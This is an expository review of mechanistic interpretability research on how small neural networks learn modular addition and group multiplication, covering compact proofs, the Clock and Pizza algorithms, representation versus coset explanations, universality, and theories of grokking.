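If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to predict its accuracy without running it on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test an explanation by using it to prove that a network answers at least a certain share of all inputs correctly. They judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the real accuracy. A computer can check all of a small network's inputs in seconds, so the proof is useful for exposing gaps in the explanation, not for the guarantee itself. Where the explanation is incomplete, the proof must assume the worst case, so Gross and colleagues compare the proof to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most harmful values possible.

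Their networks had to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They do this by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks and wrote 102 kinds of proof. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's separate paths one by one | about 34 million | 95.3% |
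| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs lose accuracy mainly because of small, noise-like deviations from the explanation. These deviations do little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up.

Yip and colleagues applied the idea to modular addition by treating the neurons as rectangles under a curve. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so the gap between the curve and a rectangle at any point is at most twice that point's distance from the neuron's phase. This bounds the total error for all input pairs without running the network on any of them. For the four key frequencies of their main model, the bounds on relative error range from 0.48 to 0.70, while the actual errors are 0.03 to 0.05. A bound of 1 or more would be worthless. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap between the bounds and the actual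 errors to rectangles that are too wide in one place making up for narrow ones next to them, an effect they do not yet understand. The bounds apply only to the MLP's approximation of the integral, not to the accuracy of the whole network.

Wu and colleagues obtained guarantees on accuracy for S5. In their explanation, a network stores small sets of points, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and each rearrangement shuffles the points within a set. The proof first constructs an ideal network that follows this explanation exactly. The ideal network is symmetric, so its logit for the right answer exceeds the next highest by the same margin for every pair of inputs, and a single run is enough to find that margin. The proof then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right.

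The researchers trained 100 networks. For 45 of them, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and it took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking all 14,400 pairs. For about half the networks, it guaranteed nothing. Many of these turned out not to fit the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the neurons it requires. A proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. That doesn't refute the coset explanation, because whoever translated it into a proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. A compact proof that succeeds is strong evidence for an explanation, but one that fails is only weak evidence against it. The reverse is true of interventions, where failure is more informative than success.

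### Can several explanations fit one network?

More than one explanation may pass such tests. Méloux and colleagues looked for alternative explanations in a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different parts of the network that each reproduced its answers perfectly on their own. On average, each part could be interpreted as a circuit of logic gates in 536 ways, giving more than 45,000 interpretations in total. They also took two different algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where each would pass every patching test. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

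XOR has only four possible inputs, so it constrains an explanation much less than a modular addition table, which has thousands. The experiments partly support this objection, since networks that had to compute several logic gates at once, up to four, allowed fewer explanations. But increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Nobody can enumerate the explanations for a network with 512 neurons, so it is unclear which effect is stronger there.

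Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. Researchers could accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. Or they could demand more, for example that an explanation account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a given model is a well-defined quantity. If so, researchers can rank explanations by fit, but the two best could still fit equally well and be incompatible.

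Rival explanations can also turn out to be parts of the same explanation. Chughtai and colleagues explained a network trained on S5 using matrices that represent the rearrangements, and Stander and colleagues later explained the same kind of network using cosets. Wu and colleagues gave their own account and proved that a neuron's input weights have the structure it describes if and only if they have both of the properties the earlier groups had noticed. Each earlier group had described a real feature of the neurons but left the rest of the mechanism unexplained.

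### When to measure

All these methods give a result for one moment in training, and a network can go on changing after its answers are right. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, followed the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of directions that it uses. If sᵢ is the share of the embedding's energy in direction i, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ sᵢ log sᵢ),

so ten equally strong directions give a rank of 10. Many papers report this number, or one like it, as a measure of how simple the learned solution is.

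Truong trained networks without attention on addition and multiplication modulo 59, fixing the overall size of their weights at various levels. The effective rank at grokking, when test accuracy first reached 90%, was typically three to five times its final value. In the networks that learned addition fastest, it fell from about 50 to about 7. The fall took a median of 17,000 to 18,000 further steps, about as long as grokking had taken. Measuring the rank at grokking could also miss later differences between networks. At two neighbouring weight levels, the ranks were 46 and 48 at grokking, but 42 and 12 at the end of training.

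For transformers that Truong trained to convergence, the early reading was only 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. Adding layer normalisation, a common step that rescales the vectors inside a network, made the problem worse. Only 25% of the fall in rank was complete at grokking, compared with 87% without it, though this comparison used few runs. The rank may also change after long training. In some networks it settled at about 22 after grokking and much later fell to about 4.

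Truong doesn't say that any particular study reached a wrong conclusion, and the main spectra for addition and multiplication seem to have been measured late enough in training. Nanda and colleagues and Nguyen both trained for 40,000 epochs, and test loss had finished its sharp fall by about epoch 14,000. Measuring too early is more likely to have affected comparisons between types of network. The gap between 98.5% and 75% in the top five frequencies reflects a difference in what the networks learn only if both embeddings had stopped changing when they were measured.

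Low-rank embeddings are not a reliable sign that a model has generalised. Hampton and colleagues compared standard transformers with a variant that keeps its internal vectors at length 1. After 50,000 epochs, the standard embeddings had an effective dimension of about 23 and the variant's about 80, yet the variant had generalised much sooner. Accuracy can also fall after a model first generalises. All 25 of the study's standard two-layer runs passed 95% accuracy on the test pairs at some point, but 22 of them later fell to 95% or below at least once.

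## Do all such networks learn the same algorithm?

Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, whose weights vary with the input, and the other had fixed attention weights that always counted a and b equally. Both networks placed the residues on circles and learned the whole table, but they computed the answers from the circles differently. The network with ordinary attention behaved like the Clock algorithm, which multiplies sines and cosines. The other used the Pizza algorithm, which averages the points for a and b and takes absolute values.

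### The Pizza

The Pizza starts from the same two points as the Clock, (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb), and takes the point halfway between them:

(x, y) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The factor in front depends only on a − b and the rest only on a + b, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. On a clock face, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 10 and 7 all add up to 5, and their midpoints lie on the line through 2½ and 8½. The points closer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices of the disc, which give the algorithm its name.

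The network now has to work out which line the midpoint is on. Since the midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, opposite points must give the same result, and absolute values ensure this. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b).

Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the matching sine:

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| sin w(a + b).

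These are the coordinates of the point for the sum, scaled down by a factor that depends on a − b. The last step, scoring the candidates, is the same as in the Clock.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the midpoint is (−0.562, −0.704). The two formulas give −0.143 and 0.794, while doubling the angle exactly would give −0.200 and 0.878. The approximation still gives the correct answer, 2, the highest score, at 0.81. The next-highest scores are 0.53 for 1 and 0.47 for 3. Trained networks spread this step over many neurons and come closer to the exact values.

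The Pizza algorithm works poorly for points on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums of 8, 10 and 12. With an odd modulus, no two points are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite points still give a very short midpoint vector. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of their Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, with failures at particular values of a − b. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. The network had three more circles, each at twice the frequency of one of the first three. Doubling the frequency puts nearly opposite points close together, and with all six circles the network got every answer right.

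### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues devised two tests to classify networks automatically. One compares how the logits respond to a small change in the embedding of a and to the same change in the embedding of b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the responses are identical. In the Clock, which multiplies them, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. On a scale where 1 means identical responses, the Pizza network scored 0.99 and the Clock network scored 0.33.

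The other test uses the logit of the right answer, which should be the same for every pair in the Clock but shrinks in the Pizza as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured how much this logit varies among pairs with the same a − b, as a share of its variation among all pairs. The share was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

They then trained many transformers with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. At a width of 128, networks with weak attention learned the Pizza and networks with strong attention learned the Clock, with a sharp change from one to the other. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Their explanation is that extra width makes the linear layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number. Networks near the boundary may use the Pizza on some circles and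 the Clock on others.

This classification covers only the networks that passed a test for circular embeddings, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the residues along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and nobody has worked out how those networks add. But the test requires the main principal components to be almost pure waves, so it can reject a network whose components mix several circles of similar size.

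### Rearrangements: matrices or cosets?

The circles are one example of a representation, which every finite group has. A representation assigns a square matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for a ∘ b. For modular addition, the matrix for a can be the one that rotates a plane by the angle wa, and each frequency gives a different representation. The six rearrangements of three objects also have a representation in the plane. If the objects are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each rearrangement is a rotation or a reflection of the triangle.

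A representation is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller ones. The triangle's representation is irreducible because no line through the centre stays in place under all six matrices. The 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates are reducible, since all of them leave the direction (1, 1, 1) unchanged.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks use these matrices to learn any group. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. The logit for c is the trace, or character, of the final matrix, which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. If c is right, the final matrix is the identity, which has the largest trace. In the triangle's representation, the right answer scores 2 and every wrong one scores 0 or −1. For rotations, the trace is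 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the Clock is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer and no attention, trained on S5, the 120 rearrangements of five objects. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in its logits. One is four-dimensional, and the other is the sign, which is 1 for rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The embeddings used only 17 independent directions out of a possible 120, which matches the total number of entries in the two representations' matrices, one 4 × 4 and the other 1 × 1.

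Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the one-dimensional sign representation. Their explanation uses cosets. A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, and combining all its elements with one fixed element of the larger group gives a coset. Among the orderings of the letters A, B and C, the two that leave C last, ABC and BAC, form a subgroup. Its cosets group the six orderings by whether C is last (ABC, BAC), middle (ACB, BCA) or first (CAB, CBA). Combining from the other side groups them by which letter comes last.

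One of their example neurons in S5 detects whether the combined rearrangement moves the object in fifth place to first place. The first rearrangement moves that object to place k and adds 2k − 6 to the neuron's input. The second moves the object in place j to first place and adds 6 − 2j. The total, 2(k − j), is zero exactly when k = j, which is when the fifth object ends up first. ReLU passes on positive totals, and a partner neuron with the signs reversed covers negative ones. When either neuron is active, the output layer favours rearrangements that do not move the fifth object to first place. There are 25 combinations of starting and finishing place, and testing them all identifies a single rearrangement.

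Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the group of 720 rearrangements of six objects. For over 99% of the neurons, they found a subgroup whose cosets explained some of the variation in the neuron's input, and usually nearly all of it. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, as one would expect if neurons work in pairs.

Both accounts can correctly describe the same neuron. In the example, the contributions −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 are the positions of five equidistant points in four-dimensional space, projected onto a line. The matrices of the four-dimensional representation permute those five points. The neuron's input is therefore both a combination of matrix entries and constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues found both properties in every network they examined, including the half that their own fuller explanation did not fit.

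They also pointed out that Chughtai and colleagues do not explain how ReLU could multiply matrices, and that Stander and colleagues do not explain why the network learns these particular values when many others would also cancel. The combined account explains why, in the earlier results, networks learned one of S5's two four-dimensional representations of this kind much more often than the other. The smallest set of points that the matrices shuffle has 5 members for the common representation and 10 for the rare one. A complete circuit needs a neuron for each pair of points, so it takes at least 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the rare one.

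A 2026 experiment tested the two accounts further on two groups of 104 elements, the symmetries of a regular 52-sided polygon and the less familiar dicyclic group. The groups have the same character table, which lists the traces of all irreducible representations, but very different subgroups. In transformers trained on either group, a probe often identified the answer's coset with 100% accuracy. However, the few representations that the network used already contained this information, so the cosets added no further information.

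This result is weaker evidence than it seems. The probes covered only normal subgroups, whose left and right cosets are the same. The only normal subgroup of interest in S5 is the group of even permutations, which determines the sign, and the other neurons that Stander and colleagues described use subgroups that are not normal. The experiment also included no ablation that could show whether the networks multiply matrices.

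### One template for all of them?

Cosets cannot directly explain addition modulo 113, because 113 is prime and so the group has no subgroups except 0 alone and the whole group. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a looser notion of coset that covers primes, and argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are all versions of one algorithm.

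Their account is modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a calculation with a composite modulus into calculations with smaller moduli. Suppose the answer modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder restricts the answer to the coset {3, 10, 17, ...}, and the second restricts it to {10, 23, 36, ...}. The only residue modulo 91 in both cosets is 10.

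For a prime modulus, McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with approximate cosets, which are runs of neighbours on the circle for one frequency. At frequency 14 modulo 113, residues 8 apart are neighbours, so 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 form an approximate coset around 17. A neuron tuned to this frequency is active on such a run, which narrows down the answer. Runs at other frequencies contain different residues, and the right answer is the residue they all share.

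This picture leads to a prediction about the number of frequencies. Suppose that a network adds up the cosine scores at m random frequencies for a modulus n. With a probability of at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = ½ and δ = ¼, seven frequencies are enough for the modulus 113, and 19 are enough for a modulus of a million. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, whether prime or composite. The exception is a network with a single hidden layer that reads the one-hot vectors directly. It uses all of the roughly n/2 frequencies, as He and colleagues' network for addition modulo 23 did. Adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

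They also fitted waves to the neurons of networks with one to four layers. In most settings, replacing the first-layer neurons with the fitted waves left accuracy at 100%. With modulus 66, where exact cosets exist, every architecture favoured frequencies that produce them, although a single network often had only one such frequency alongside several others.

The main weakness of the universality claim is that it is easy to satisfy. A ReLU neuron whose input is a single wave must be active on a run of neighbours around a circle, so approximate cosets follow almost by definition once the network has learned the waves. The logarithmic growth is stronger evidence, because it could have turned out otherwise. McCracken and colleagues tested only modular addition, relied on Stander and colleagues for permutation groups, and left the many groups in between for later work. They also say the coset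 results refute the account based on representations, but the analysis by Wu and colleagues does not support that conclusion.

### A table that is not a group

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the wave analysis from modular addition to every finite group in which the order in which two elements are combined makes no difference. Any such group amounts to several separate modular additions, such as adding hours on a clock and days of the week, and each wave then has one frequency per addition. The analysis also applies to multiplication modulo a prime, which Nguyen's logarithms turn into addition. It does not apply to multiplication modulo a composite number, because some nonzero residues have no inverse. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both give 12, so nothing can undo multiplication by 3.

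Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, trained the usual one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. They started from the fact that the residues can be sorted into classes by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. When the modulus has no repeated prime factor, as with 165, each class is a group under multiplication. Modulo 6, for example, the classes are {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}. The identity in {2, 4} is 4, since 4 × 2 = 8 leaves the remainder 2 and 4 × 4 = 16 leaves 4. They hypothesize that the network first determines the class of the answer and then scores the candidates within it by characters, using inverses that exist only inside that class.

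The embeddings fit this hypothesis well. In the class of the 80 residues that have inverses, 8 of the 79 possible frequencies contained 97% of the embeddings' energy. One attention head weighted a and b according to their classes, while the other three showed finer, wave-like patterns. The predicted characters explained 71% to 99% of the variance in the logits, depending on the class.

The highest of these figures comes from a class with only two members, and the lowest from the largest class. Chen and colleagues compared only candidates within the correct class, so the fit is not evidence of how the network picks the class. They stress that their evidence is correlational. A modulus with a repeated prime factor, such as 12, has classes that are not groups, and how a network handles those is unknown.

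### Without attention, without neurons, and with pictures

Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* shows how little machinery the wave solution needs. Its network has no attention, and each hidden neuron squares its input. With w standing for the neuron's frequency times 2π/p, the neuron computes

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ))²

and contributes to the logit of c with weight cos(wc + φ + ψ), where φ and ψ are random phases. Multiplying this out gives the Clock's score, cos w(a + b − c), plus unwanted terms that cancel over many neurons, as in He and colleagues' network. Plain gradient descent, without weight decay, finds weights that nearly follow the same rule: the output phase is close to the sum of the two input phases.

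Like the Pizza, this network adds a's wave to b's and then applies a function that ignores the sign. It never multiplies the two waves directly, yet it produces the Clock's scores because a and b have separate phases. If they shared one (φ = ψ), the same calculation would give cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos w(a + b − c), which, like the Pizza's score, is zero when a and b are at opposite points. This may be why Zhong and colleagues found that networks without attention gave much less Pizza-like logits when they received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

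In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained a model without neurons or gradient descent. Their model, a kernel machine, predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. After each exact fit to the training data, their procedure measures which input directions affect the output most, stretches the inputs along them, and fits again. For addition modulo 61, training error was zero in every round, but test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%.

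The matrix used for the stretching developed a pattern in which each row repeats the row above it, shifted by one place. For multiplication, the pattern appeared after Mallinar and colleagues reordered the residues by discrete logarithm. They prove that a kernel machine with such features carries out the same Fourier calculation that others have found in neural networks. An ordinary kernel machine could also learn the table using random matrices with the shifted pattern, so the method doesn't depend on choosing a few good frequencies. The waves seem to come from the structure of the table more than from anything peculiar to transformers.

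*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies addition modulo 23 with pictures of the letters A to W standing for the residues. A diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise, receives pictures of two letters and has to draw the letter for their sum. With one fixed picture per letter, the model grokked the task, using the frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. Its attention weights and the vectors they mix both contained waves for the separate inputs. Products such as cos wa sin wb dominated the input to the MLP's activation function, in the combinations that the trigonometric identities require.

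This is close to the Clock as Nanda and colleagues described it, and is evidence against the view of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues that multiplication before the MLP doesn't occur naturally. Kim and colleagues found that when they used 256 different pictures of each letter, the model determined the answer in the early, noisy steps and refined the drawing in the later ones. If they inserted a wrong letter late in the process, the model could no longer correct it.

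### What counts as the same algorithm?

Whether two networks have learned the same thing depends on how much has to match. The table compares a Clock with a Pizza, and with another Clock trained from different starting weights:

| What has to match | Clock and Pizza | Two Clocks |
|---|---|---|
| The answers | same | same |
| The plan: place residues on circles, score candidates by cosines | same | same |
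| The operations in between | different | same |
| The frequencies | may differ | usually differ |

Under strong universality, as Chughtai and colleagues define it, all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, while under weak universality they share only the underlying principles. In their experiments, networks with different starting weights varied in which representations they learned, how many they learned and in what order. The researchers take this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

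Some differences in frequency are only differences in labelling. Multiplying every residue by the same non-zero number modulo 113 leaves the addition table unchanged but multiplies all the frequencies by a common factor. Relabelling the residues can therefore always match two networks with one circle each, but it can match two networks with five circles only if their frequencies are in the same proportions.

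If only its three main circles are kept, a Clock network can still get every answer right, but a Pizza network fails on pairs that are nearly opposite on those circles. Predicting these failures requires knowing which operations the network uses. Both networks, and the kernel machine, add residues using waves, so that description doesn't explain the failures. Saying that a network computes modular addition is even less informative, because the same is true of a lookup table with all 12,769 answers.

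## Why does training replace memorised answers with a general method?

A lookup table and a rule for addition fit the training pairs equally well, and training does not reward the rule for also answering the held-out pairs correctly. Yet many networks that have memorised their training pairs go on to learn the rule.

Training continues to change the network after it gets every training example right, because the loss also depends on the margin between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one. With 113 possible answers and equal logits for all the wrong ones, a margin of 10 gives a loss of about 0.005, and a margin of 20 gives about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Training therefore keeps pushing the logits apart, while weight decay shrinks the weights. A memorised table and a general rule that give the same answers can need weights of different sizes to reach the same margin.

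### Two methods in one network

Nanda and colleagues looked for both methods in earlier versions of their modulus 113 network. They already knew the five key frequencies the network would end up using, and they used them to define two progress measures. For the restricted loss, they kept only the part of the logits made of waves in a + b at the key frequencies, which shows how well the Clock would do alone. For the excluded loss, they deleted the key frequencies instead and measured the loss on the training pairs. Stored answers should survive this deletion, because a lookup table spreads over all frequencies.

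| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | rises | starts to fall | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, training and test loss barely change for 8,000 epochs, but deleting the key frequencies does more and more damage to the network's answers for training pairs. The network increasingly relies on these frequencies for those answers, while the remaining memorised solution still spoils its predictions for unseen pairs. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy improved before the full network's did. Test accuracy rises suddenly during cleanup, after the network has slowly built the general method.

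In four more runs with different starting weights, memorisation again ended near epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. The progress measures do not predict when the transition will happen.

A table of random answers shows how large a network's weights must be when it can only memorise. No rule connects the entries, so the network has to store the ones it is trained on and can do no better than chance on the others. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on random answers, varying the training set size and the strength of weight decay. Networks that had to store more entries needed larger weights to give the right answers a particular logit. The paper compared them with networks that were trained on large parts of the real addition table and produced their logits almost entirely from waves.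 In those networks, the number of training pairs did not affect the size of the weights needed.

The comparison depends on the real table being as hard to memorise as a random one. It may be easier, because 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 have the same answer in the real table but usually not in a random one.

### When the rule is cheaper than the table

Varma and colleagues explain grokking by how efficiently the memorising and general methods use the network's weights. A circuit is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits, and they call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces larger logits from the same total size of weights. The network learns the memorising circuit first because it is quicker to learn. If the general circuit is more efficient, training can then lower both the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising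 one.

A simulation tested this reasoning with two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training pairs. Training adjusted only the strength of each table. Test loss fell late only if the fully correct table was both more efficient and slower to learn. When it was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally quick to learn, test loss fell immediately.

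The explanation also predicts that a network can lose the rule. Below some critical number of training pairs, memorising them should require smaller weights than a general circuit. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table until they answered everything correctly, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to almost zero, which they call ungrokking, even though nothing in the smaller training set contradicted the rule. The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as they had predicted. Ungrokking is the best evidence for their account because they predicted it before observing it.

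Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of both. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended at intermediate test accuracy, including one at 83%. This is weaker evidence for the theory, which allows such mixtures but does not require them.

Nanda and colleagues had already varied the amount of data for the modulus 113:

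| Share of the table used for training | Result |
|---|---|
| 10% or 20% | no generalisation within 40,000 epochs |
| 30% to 50% | delayed generalisation, sooner with more data |
| 60% or more | immediate generalisation |

A 20% share is about 2,550 pairs, more than some of Varma and colleagues' networks needed. Those networks could take millions of epochs, so the runs at 20% may have been too short.

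Results for the modulus 53 are harder to explain. When trained on 30% of the table, only about 840 pairs, Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised with a weight decay of 5 but not with the usual 1. If the strength of weight decay doesn't affect the critical size, both settings should eventually give the same result. The weaker setting may only have delayed generalisation beyond the end of training, but nobody has shown this.

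A larger problem for the account is that networks sometimes grok without any weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may itself favour efficient circuits.

### Margins, features and rounding errors

Margin maximisation could be one cause. As the logits grow, gradient descent can drift towards the weights that give the largest margin for their size. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) summarises proofs about such weights. Morwani and colleagues proved that if a wide network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons, trained on the whole addition table, has the largest possible margin for a particular measure of weight size, then each neuron uses a single frequency and the neurons together use all of them. The proof describes the best solution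 but doesn't show when a network reaches it.

The network with the largest margin for a given size of weights also has the smallest weights for that margin, so margin maximisation and circuit efficiency are closely related. Neither explains why the general method is slow to appear.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay in generalisation to the network's features, meaning the patterns of internal activity that inputs produce. In the lazy regime, small changes to the weights are enough to fit the training answers, so the features stay close to their random starting state and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. In the later, rich regime, the features change and a general solution becomes possible. They expect a delay if the network starts in the lazy regime, its initial features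 suit the task badly, and the training set is large enough for the network to generalise eventually but not immediately.

If this account is right, the delay should depend on the starting weights. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear networks, says that smaller initial weights or larger target values move a network out of the lazy regime, and reports that such changes removed the delay in several experiments. This is good evidence about the timing, but it doesn't explain which solution a network eventually settles on, as Varma and colleagues do. The two accounts are compatible, and *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines elements of both. It describes a fast approach to the lazy solution, then a slow move towards the rich one, which weight decay can trigger or speed up.

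Rounding errors may explain why networks without weight decay so often fail to generalise. Turning logits into probabilities involves summing their exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the right answer's logit leads a wrong answer's by about 17, adding the wrong answer's exponential no longer changes the sum. When this happens for every wrong answer, the computed loss is exactly zero although the true loss is not, and learning can stall. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this softmax collapse. Its experiments avoided the problem by using 64-bit arithmetic or replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, and networks then generalised on the usual tasks without any weight penalty.

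Grokking therefore requires neither weight decay nor a fall in the overall size of the weights. Rounding errors do not explain every case either, since *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) analyses a simple model that groks without weight decay or rounding errors.

### How one frequency comes to dominate a neuron

These accounts explain little about how a particular network arrives at its frequencies. He et al. worked this out for the network without attention they trained on addition modulo 23. Most of their proofs assume that the network trains on the whole table, its neurons square their inputs, and its initial weights are very small.

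A neuron has one input weight and one output weight for each residue. Both lists start out random, so each contains waves of all 11 frequencies. For one frequency, let α be the size of the wave in the input weights and φ its phase, and let β and ψ be the same for the output weights. Squaring a wave doubles its phase, so the neuron helps most when ψ = 2φ. The mismatch is D = 2φ − ψ. While the weights are small, the rates of change are approximately

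α′ = 2p αβ cos D

β′ = p α² cos D

D′ = −p (4β − α²/β) sin D.

No other frequency appears in these equations, so each frequency develops independently. If α and β start out equal, the mismatch moves towards zero, according to the last equation. The wave grows faster as the phases match better and as the wave gets larger.

Small initial differences therefore become large ones. Suppose that two frequencies both have matching phases and α = √2 β, but one starts out 20% larger. When the larger one has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown fourfold. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has grown less than sixfold. (The equations are accurate only while the weights are small.) He and colleagues also prove that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch very probably comes to dominate the neuron. The random starting weights thus determine which frequency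 each neuron uses.

The neurons still have to produce one answer together. If every frequency has equally many neurons, with equally strong weights and evenly spread phases, the logit of a candidate c is proportional to

−1 + (p/2)[c = a + b] + (p/4)([c = 2a] + [c = 2b]),

where each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the right answer, 14, scores 10.5. The candidates 10 and 18 score 4.75, and all others score −1. The two unwanted peaks arise because, as in the Pizza, the signal weakens when a and b are nearly opposite on a circle. As the weights grow, the gap between 10.5 and 4.75 widens in proportion, and the probability of the right answer approaches 1.

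A network that trains on the whole table has no unseen pairs, so these proofs don't cover grokking. He and colleagues studied grokking experimentally by training the network on 75% of the table with weight decay. By about step 2,200, it had fitted the training pairs and reached about 70% test accuracy. But it was right only on test pairs whose mirror image, such as 9 + 5 for 5 + 9, was in the training set. This network adds the two inputs together at the start, so it treats a pair and its mirror image identically.

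At that point most neurons already had a leading frequency, mixed with noise at other frequencies. Weight decay then removed much of the noise while the leading waves kept growing. The total size of the weights rose until about step 10,000, by which time test accuracy was close to 100%, and then fell. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, the weights shrank throughout circuit formation, and the model did not use the key frequencies while memorising. The memorising solution in He and colleagues' network was a noisy version of the general one, so the idea of two separate circuits fits it less well.

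### Can a network improve while its loss stays flat?

In most grokking experiments, the training loss is close to zero when the network starts to generalise. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan asked whether a network could generalise while its loss stayed clearly above zero. They trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, using an update rule whose steps have a fixed length even when the gradient is tiny. They chose in advance to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. In all 20 runs, the network answered every training pair correctly throughout this window and its training loss varied by less than 8%, yet held-out accuracy rose from zero to over 90%.

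They also used the training pairs to fit a separate output layer to the hidden activity, without putting it into the network. This separate layer reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The hidden layer therefore contained enough information to generalise before the network's own output layer used it well. This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that the general method forms before test accuracy rises.

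The share of the hidden activity that depends only on a + b rose from about 2% to 12%. Even the ideal network in Morwani and colleagues' proof reaches only 40%, because squaring also produces terms in a − b, 2a and 2b.

In one-block transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 89 and 113, the training loss rose while held-out accuracy approached 100%. A network can therefore generalise without fitting its training data more closely. However, these experiments used unusual update rules, and the proofs start from specially constructed weights. They show that this can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

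### How much depends on chance?

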